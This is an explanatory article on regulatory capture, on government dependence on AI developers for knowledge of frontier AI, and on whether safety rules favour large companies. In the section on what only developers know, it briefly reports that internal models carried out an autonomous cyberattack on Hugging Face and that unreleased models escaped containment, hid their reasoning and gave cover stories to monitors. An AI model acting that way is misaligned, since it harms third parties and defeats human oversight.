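# Regulatory capture and government understanding of frontier AI risks

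## What governments know about frontier AI and whom they learn it from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few companies train these models, and governments that want to limit the risks learn much of what they know from those companies. Some critics fear that this dependence lets the companies shape the rules in their own favour, which is known as regulatory capture. Others fear that officials who keep the industry at a distance will regulate, or fail to regulate, something they don't understand. A third fear is that governments will understand and control powerful AI well enough to use it against their own citizens.

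### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A model is the trained program inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which a company adjusts by processing vast amounts of text, code and other data on specialised chips. One general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which are systems that carry out long series of steps with little human prompting.

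Frontier models are improving quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and they have usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

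Training on that scale is expensive, so there are few frontier developers. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai follow closely, and they often release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the best recent open models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

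Governments take an interest in frontier AI because of the harm it might do. Criminals or hostile states could use it to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Developers could lose control of a system that acts against their intentions. A company or state that controls the strongest systems could gain power that nobody else can check. Amodei considers the cyber risk already present, expects that biological risks may follow soon, and thinks serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not be far behind. President Trump, however, has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as the Hindustan Times noted in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who sell AI, which makes them easier to dismiss.

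### What only the developer knows

Anyone can question a released chatbot, but much of what a regulator would want to know is in records and machines that the developer owns.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion, but OpenAI had to explain where it came from. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a parliamentary committee asked Britain's AI minister for an update on the incident seven weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

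Outsiders can learn even less about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than any publicly available, and that staff have found these models difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some also described models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the humans who monitor them. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but Amodei has since confirmed some of this reporting, according to the Axios story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A ministry would have needed the companies' cooperation, or an employee willing to talk, to learn as much.

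The same is true of a developer's safety test results, since the developer decides which tests to run, how hard to push and how much to publish. It is also true of the company's security, above all how well it guards its model parameters against thieves, and of its plans. For example, outsiders learned that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks when Amodei said so in an essay on 30 November 2026, which The Business Times covered in *‘Beyond our control’*.

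The company knows things about its systems that the regulator does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. But officials can study open-weight models without anyone's permission, and governments know things that companies don't, particularly about weapons and foreign spies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews of new models, relies partly on this last point when he argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace the state. Developers still know much more than governments about the strongest closed models.

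### The public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It studies what the models can do, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, and advises ministers, but it does not license models or fine companies. The web page carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) places it within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. The House of Commons letter addressed the AI minister at a department with a different name, so the website may predate a reorganisation in Whitehall.

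The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence". The office is small, and its mandate, as set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, oddly combines examining AI companies with defending them overseas. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities through voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also serves as industry's primary point of contact in the government and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

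CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. At that point it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Britain, by contrast, gave its AI Security Institute another £120 million in its autumn 2026 budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The same budget set aside £165 million for a new biosecurity initiative, which will also rely on up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

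The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises how developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them, which are legal powers that the British and American institutes lack.

In the United States, the binding rules have so far come from the states. Amodei lists three laws that his company supported, which are SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York has given oversight to an office within its Department of Financial Services. Illinois joined the other two states in 2026. State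 officials will receive documents that companies write about themselves, which will give them more information than they had before but much less than they would get from examining the models.

### How knowledge reaches a prime minister

Events in late November 2026 show how these channels work. When Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July, AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The Department for Work and Pensions then suffered a cyberattack, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do about it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

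That weekend the directors of the AI Security Institute also wrote to Burnham. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The prime minister therefore had an independent, expert source alongside the two executives, but that source relied partly on data from AI developers. The magazine Inc. Russia, which summarised the letter, reports that the directors drew on three years of research into frontier models and on data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Some of the most striking numbers came from the companies. Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026,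 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that a considerable part of the statistics rested on the developers' internal estimates.

The numbers may still be right. But a company might inflate them, since it sells AI agents and wants to look ahead of its rivals, or understate them to avoid alarming a regulator. An official who has only the company's figures can't tell whether they are too high or too low. The letter also pointed out that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so public authorities risk learning what AI can do only after a long delay.

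At present, governments also often need a company's consent to get access to its models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released findings within six days of the announcement. By September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded the institute, has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

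### Three dangers

The first danger is that rules come to serve the companies' interests. Established companies may obtain rules that keep competitors out, or companies may get rules weakened, delayed or blocked. When Amodei called in November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". In the story that Ya Libnan reprinted, Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb such fixed costs and small makers of custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and customise.

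The second danger is that a government doesn't understand frontier AI. It may miss a serious threat, overreact to a minor one, or write expensive rules that protect nobody. Amodei concedes that legislation in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the real sources of risk, because no one yet knew what form the risks would take. Officials who have access to a model must also know how to examine it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

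The third danger is that officials in a government that understands and controls powerful AI could use it to escape legal limits, repress people or stay in office. There are early signs of unease about who might hold such control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, subject to executive discretion and secrecy. None of this amounts to misuse, and others quoted in the same report think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. But an agency that answers privately to the head of government would find it hard to refuse his requests.

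A remedy for one of these dangers can worsen another, as a hypothetical case shows. A company briefs a ministry on a model that it will release in six weeks. Its engineers say that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals, that their safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks they tried, and that the government should make every developer pass the same test. Two officials in the room can follow the technical annex, but neither can check it.

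If the ministry accepts the advice, it will have learned of the danger early and will get a workable rule, but the rule will reward what this company does well, and a smaller rival will have to pay for a testing team it can't afford. The minister could foresee this and ban private briefings. Then no company would draft the rule, but the ministry would hear about the hospital software only when everybody else does.

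Her successor goes further and makes the company hand over a full copy of the model without its safeguards. He hires forty engineers, many of them from the industry, to test it in a government building. Officials can now check the company's claims. But they also have a tool that can break into hospital computers, and very likely those of newspapers and opposition parties, and the law doesn't limit who else in government may borrow it. Parliament could forbid the state to keep such a copy, but the ministry would then be back to relying on two officials and a technical annex.

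## What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the influence of the regulated industry. Anyone who alleges it is claiming both that the public is worse off than it would have been under another policy open to the government, and that the industry's influence explains why the government didn't choose that policy. The outcome may be a law, a failure to enforce a law, or the absence of a law that would have done good, but a proposal alone is not enough. When David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", he was talking about a proposal, so he had at most identified an attempt at capture.

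### Why capture is hard to prove

Harm to the public is hard to show because people disagree about what the public interest is. In their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) mention two possible measures, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but don't pick one. They ask anyone who alleges capture to offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could defeat it. In an article for the economics and politics website ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims that a legislature wrote into a statute. That works for an agency that has drifted from its instructions, but it helps less with frontier AI, where much of the argument is about which statutes to pass, and where companies can influence the legislature too.

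A bad result doesn't prove regulatory capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) writes that American banking regulators spent most of two decades giving the financial industry what it wanted, and he thinks many of their policies contributed to the crisis that began in 2007. But he concedes that a reasonable bet can end in disaster, and that people could plausibly disagree about many of the decisions when regulators made them.

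Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like a favour to the bank, but, as Kwak notes, one can also argue that sparing banks fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper.

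Industry influence is just as hard to establish, because almost every regulation benefits someone. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that a search for the winners is "virtually certain to succeed". In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Scholars commonly attribute this to quiet influence by existing stations, which wanted to keep out competitors. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports that when Moss and a colleague checked the historical record, they found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

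Even a document that shows what a company hoped for may be weak evidence that it captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and that the older it got, the more it would see things as the railways did. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

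Daniel Carpenter and David Moss want an allegation of capture to include an account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Few cases meet this standard. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter the American market until it was abolished, comes closest, but even there they find the industry's action and intent hard to prove. They accept that the standard will miss some real cases, but believe false accusations are currently more common.

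Their requirement of intent is too strict in one respect. They write that capture occurs only if the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. Read literally, this would exclude a company whose executives had convinced themselves that whatever helps the company helps everybody, a fairly common belief among executives. It should be enough that the company deliberately sought the policy. Whether it knew the policy would do harm affects how much we should blame it, but the public loses just as much either way. Their definition also requires a consistent or repeated shift, which suits an agency that makes hundreds of decisions but is a worse fit for a parliament that passes one AI law.

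### Theories of how capture happens

The most famous theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply (Stigler, 1971). His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, list the four things he thought an industry could want from that power: subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules that hamper substitutes for its products or help complementary products, and fixed prices. An industry generally does better by keeping newcomers out than by seeking subsidies, because newcomers will claim a share of the subsidies. Politicians go along with this because most voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few pounds, while the companies that gain millions do study it and can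 repay politicians with donations, jobs and help at elections.

For frontier AI, the theory predicts capture through barriers to entry, with established developers asking governments to require licences or tests that smaller rivals can't afford.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his fame suggests. He found that in the 1930s American states set tighter limits on trucks where railway hauls were shorter and trucks competed more directly with railways. But states with long railway hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. He also found that states tended to license larger occupations earlier, but he called this result "not robust", and it might only mean that states licensed the trades people used most. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, but claimed that "as a rule" industries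 acquire it for their own benefit. Industries have opposed too many new regulations for that to be true, as ProMarket (2021) objected in an appraisal fifty years after Stigler's article.

Stigler said little about the difference between legislators and the officials who work for them. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued that a legislature puts up with a regulator who serves the industry because it can't see everything the regulator sees. In *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the theory and evidence, Dal Bó (2006) used a similar model to explain how companies gain influence.

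The model has three players. A company knows its own costs. A legislature sets what the company may earn but doesn't know those costs, so it employs a regulator to investigate. The regulator sometimes finds proof that the costs are low and otherwise finds nothing. It can't forge proof but can hide it. If the proof comes out, the legislature cuts what the company may earn. If the regulator claims to have found nothing, the legislature has to allow higher earnings in case the costs really are high, and the company keeps an extra profit, R.

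The company will therefore pay up to R for silence. It can't easily pay in cash, and a favour such as a future job is usually worth less to the regulator than it costs the company. Suppose that each pound the company spends is worth k pounds to the regulator, where k is less than one. The legislature can then keep the regulator honest by paying a reward, s, for proof, as long as

s ≥ kR.

For example, if silence is worth £10 million to the company and k is one half, a reward of £5 million is enough. The legislature can also reduce R. In Laffont and Tirole's model, it does this by giving companies weaker incentives to cut costs, accepting some waste so that it can pay the regulator less to stay honest.

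With frontier AI, an official is more likely to hide a model's dangerous ability than a firm's low costs. An official who discovers such an ability during pre-deployment testing, and who hopes to work for the developer next year, could report that the tests were inconclusive. The economic model explains why that report would be valuable to the developer, but not how often officials trade such reports for jobs. In 2006, Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly correct, though less so each year.

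In other theories the official is honest. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which, as Kwak summarises her argument, interest groups can get a favourable result by flooding an agency with complicated material. This works because American agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule. Twenty technical annexes would easily swamp a ministry with only two people who can follow them, and a small charity on the other side might have nobody to read them. Information capture is hard to prove because a long submission may just be thorough.

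In his own theory, cultural capture, Kwak argues that regulators are more inclined to adopt a view if it comes from people they regard as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. Laboratory experiments support the psychology behind this theory. In one, participants offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly based on their answers to a trivia quiz.

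He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to a visitor he took to be from the bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

Engineers who move between AI laboratories and government testing teams could easily come to feel the same way. But Kwak admits that nobody will usually be able to prove that such feelings decided a policy, since an official always has other reasons for a belief. He also says that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that companies set out to shape officials' thinking and that the public was harmed as a result.

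Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how a self-interested company can benefit from somebody else's good reputation. The name comes from American laws that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are undoubtedly sincere, but worries that their concerns give political cover to rules whose costs fall hardest on small companies.

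The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains well how a bad rule might pass, but good rules can pass in the same way. A Sunday ban on alcohol sales may reduce drunkenness even if it enriches bootleggers. The theory also applies to campaigns against regulation. A sincere believer in open innovation and a developer that wants to avoid the expense of safety tests can support the same campaign, and the believer will make it look more respectable.

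### Weak and strong capture

Suppose that somebody does prove capture. It doesn't follow that the government should abolish the rule. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which leaves a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation at all. If B stands for a regulation's benefits, K for its costs and C for the loss that capture causes, the public is left with

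B − K − C.

Capture is weak if this is still positive and strong if it is negative. (Moss and Carpenter also allow for a threshold higher than zero.)

A hypothetical testing rule for frontier models has benefits of £100 million a year and costs £60 million. If large developers distort the rule in a way that costs the public £15 million, the public still gains £25 million and should try to repair the rule. If the distortion costs £50 million, the public would be £10 million better off without the rule. Real figures for frontier AI would be extremely uncertain, since the benefits depend largely on the chance of disasters that have not happened yet.

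The calculation is less useful for corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules, delay them, keep them from being enforced or block them entirely. If companies block a good rule, the public loses all of B − K, and there is no rule to abolish. Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

The risk of capture is not by itself a reason to do nothing, because a company powerful enough to shape a bill may also be powerful enough to block it. Some arguments nonetheless go straight from capture to deregulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), for example, cites Stigler and warns that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. It concludes that legislators should rarely pass laws aimed at a particular technology and should mostly rely on general ones,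 such as those against fraud. That may well be right for some AI bills.

### Lobbying, agreement, incompetence and ideology

Lobbying becomes regulatory capture only if it succeeds in influencing policy and the public loses. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence, uses a two-part definition like this. Wei, Ezell and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because regulators need industry's technical expertise.

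Officials can also sincerely agree with a company. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, on fields so complicated that regulators depend on companies for specialised information. Policy in such a field may appear to favour the industry even when regulators are doing their best for the public, and the result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Frontier AI is such a field, so a regulator often siding with developers is weaker evidence of capture than it would be in a simpler field such as hairdresser licensing.

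An incompetent regulator can harm the public without any influence from industry. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, became a well-known example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found that the industry did have influence, but that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency in the industry's favour and given it potentially incompatible aims. The American AI centre has to both examine AI companies and defend them abroad, and this mandate could cause similar problems even if no company had asked for it. If companies had lobbied for the mandate, or for a budget too small to do the job, the resulting failures could be capture as well as incompetence.

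Some critics of AI regulation worry less about companies than about networks of donors, researchers and campaigners who share a view of AI and place people in government. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry, such as unions or activists, can distort regulation at the public's expense. Kwak mentions that some people similarly accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups.

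Such a network can have too much influence, and it should have to disclose its funding and face the same scrutiny as a company. But its influence should be called "regulatory capture" only if it is acting for the regulated industry. A company that wants to exclude its rivals has an interest that we can identify separately from the public's. A donor who wants to slow AI down because he thinks it is dangerous is acting on a view of the public interest, and whether his influence does harm depends mostly on whether that view is right. Calling his influence capture assumes that he is wrong, while "ideological influence" or "donor influence" does not. "Regulatory capture" does apply if the donor also owns a large part of a developer and presses for rules that protect it.

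### Four cases

A large developer supports a rule that every company must protect its model parameters from theft. The rule prevents serious crimes and is well worth its cost, but two small rivals can't afford to comply and close. This isn't capture, because the public is better off. It still wouldn't be capture if the developer's chief executive had written "this will finish them" in an email, though the email would be a good reason to examine the rule's details. If the rule also required an expensive certificate that did nothing for security, and the developer had put that clause in, the clause would be weak capture inside a good law.

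Suppose a developer defeats a bad rule that would have made companies file thousands of pages nobody planned to read. The developer acted only to save money, and its lobbying decided the vote. This is not capture, because the public still gained. It would be capture if legislators had a better rule ready, with short reports and real inspections, and the campaign defeated that one too, even though the developer's motive would be the same.

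It is not capture when a regulator adopts a developer's correct view that a certain test is useless, even though the company influenced the decision and profits from it. Many accusations of capture show no more than that kind of influence and profit. In this case, the company persuaded the regulator with a true reason, and the public is spared a useless test. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from cultural capture. It helps to know whether the regulator had someone with nothing to gain check the claim, and whether it has ever rejected a claim from the same company, though neither fact is conclusive. An official who simply liked the company's engineers might have reached the right decision by luck, which would be a bad way to regulate but would not be capture in this case.

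The last case is a safety advocate who sincerely fears powerful AI, campaigns for licences, and holds shares in a developer that licences would protect. She should disclose the shares, and officials should check her arguments especially carefully. But her shares don't change the costs and benefits of licensing. If licensing turns out to harm the public, we would still need to know whether the industry brought it about. A small investment wouldn't make her campaign the industry's work, but a founder's stake or a campaign budget paid by the developer might. Her sincerity doesn't settle the question either, since a developer could persuade her to support a clause that serves only the developer, and she might defend it more convincingly than a lobbyist would because she believed in it.

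## Do AI safety rules protect the largest companies?

If Stigler was right, the companies that lead in frontier AI should want safety rules that keep competitors out. Critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting exactly that since 2023, and their argument has four premises:

1. Most of the cost of complying with safety rules is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one.
2. The rules therefore hurt smaller companies, and developers of open-weight models, more than they hurt the leaders.
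3. The leaders asked for the rules or shaped them.
4. The safety gained is not worth the competition lost.

The first two premises can be true of rules that did not result from capture, so an accusation of capture also needs the third and fourth. Food hygiene law, for example, probably costs a café more per meal than it costs a restaurant chain.

### Who bears a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year for test engineers, auditors and lawyers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance. A company with $500 million would spend 2%, and one with $20 million would spend 50%.

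Paperwork is roughly a fixed cost. The study behind the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures were for makers of high-risk applications, such as software that sorts job applicants, so they are weak evidence of what frontier developers would pay. Testing is less of a fixed cost, since a company with one model has fewer tests to run than a company with ten.

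Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4% of revenue for the $50 billion company and 40% for the $500 million one. Anthropic chose to spend this much, and a smaller developer would presumably need less. But if legislators required every developer to copy Anthropic's arrangements, the $10 million figure could be far too low.

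Safety rules can also delay releases. Sacks predicts in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that if a federal body had to approve models before release, the models would wait in line like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles. A two-month wait could ruin a company with one product and three months' cash, but would be only a nuisance for a company with ten products.

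The percentages above exaggerate the problem in one way, because a company that earns $20 million usually can't afford the chips and electricity to train a frontier model, even without regulation. The exceptions are start-ups that have raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. Their compliance costs are better compared with their training budgets than with their revenue. A $10 million compliance bill adds 1% to a training budget of $1 billion. Fixed compliance costs matter most for companies somewhat behind the frontier, which can afford to train a large model but have little money to spare.

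### Where the laws draw the line

American legislators have tried to spare small companies. California's SB 53 requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish certain information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

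Other American bills are similar. Utah's HB 286 set the same computing threshold and applied its heaviest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

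The EU's AI Act also applies to developers with low revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, although the developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

If companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the company with $20 million in revenue pays nothing instead of half its revenue, and nothing changes for the largest companies. The problem shifts to companies near the threshold. A company that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue takes on a $10 million cost when it passes $500 million, and it needs another $50 million in sales to earn that back. Until its revenue reaches $550 million, it would have been better off staying below the threshold. A company that doubles its sales every year will hardly be affected, but a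 slower one might turn away customers or sell itself to a larger rival, which is what defenders of competition want to avoid.

The thresholds can also change. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold. Critics fear that a regulator set up to supervise five large companies will eventually supervise five hundred. This could happen without any change in the law, because computing gets cheaper. If a training run above the threshold costs $40 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $10 million in four years. On the other hand, a rule that exempts companies with low revenue may exempt a well-funded start-up that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold it.

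Sacks's most specific complaint is about such a threshold. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks said that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But by his account the draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

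This is a good objection to a threshold of 10²⁵, at least for expensive duties, but a much weaker one to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds are ten times higher. Since Sacks acknowledged that rules for true frontier companies could be reasonable, part of his disagreement with Anthropic is about where to set the threshold, which legislators could easily change.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

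The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies handle personal data since May 2018, is the closest thing to a measured precedent for AI safety rules. Economists have studied how it affected competition.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors some 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. These vendors provide services such as advertising and audience measurement. Websites soon cut their use of vendors for EU visitors by 15%, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

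Concentration here means the sum of the squares of each company's market share. If three companies' shares shift from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%, concentration rises by about 17%. Much of the observed increase came from growth in the relative share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

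*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects among apps. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.

So privacy law probably helped large companies for a while, even though Google and Facebook were among its main targets, and this supports the second premise. But the mechanism in the first study differs somewhat from the one in the argument about AI. Websites chose which vendors to drop and may have thought a well-known vendor was legally safer, so small vendors could lose business even if they complied cheaply. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals and banks bought only from developers with a well-known auditor.

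The GDPR also applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including app developers who work alone. SB 53 covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no one working alone trains a model on that scale. The studies are therefore a better guide to the effects of a broad AI law than to those of SB 53. They also can't show whether the fourth premise is true, because neither study compared the loss of competition with the gain in privacy.

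### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't monitor how people use their copies, stop them from removing the safeguards, or recall the model if someone finds a dangerous ability. Revenue exemptions don't solve this problem. A requirement to publish a safety plan costs this developer about as much as it costs other developers, but a requirement to block misuse after release may be impossible to meet. The second requirement would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models.

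OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, would benefit. The American Conservative suspects that open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, although he does not mention them, and calls cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3 the greatest long-term threat to his business. As an example of what the public could lose, it cites Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack on its systems. The safeguards on Anthropic's models prevented Hugging Face from using them, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model.

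Safety advocates reasonably answer that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing its parameters is more dangerous than selling supervised access to it, so the rule should treat the two differently. Such a rule would help companies that sell access, but a ban on the open sale of explosives also helps licensed quarries. This argument justifies restrictions only on models with dangerous abilities. Restricting every large open model would needlessly give up the benefits that Hugging Face found in GLM.

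Sacks argued on 30 November that a start-up that fine-tuned an open model trained with 10²⁵ operations would "presumably" inherit every duty in Anthropic's draft, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model a little extra training for a particular job. If he read the draft correctly, this is a serious flaw, but it is easy to fix. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and few start-ups that adapt a large model come close to that.

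### From Ng to Sacks

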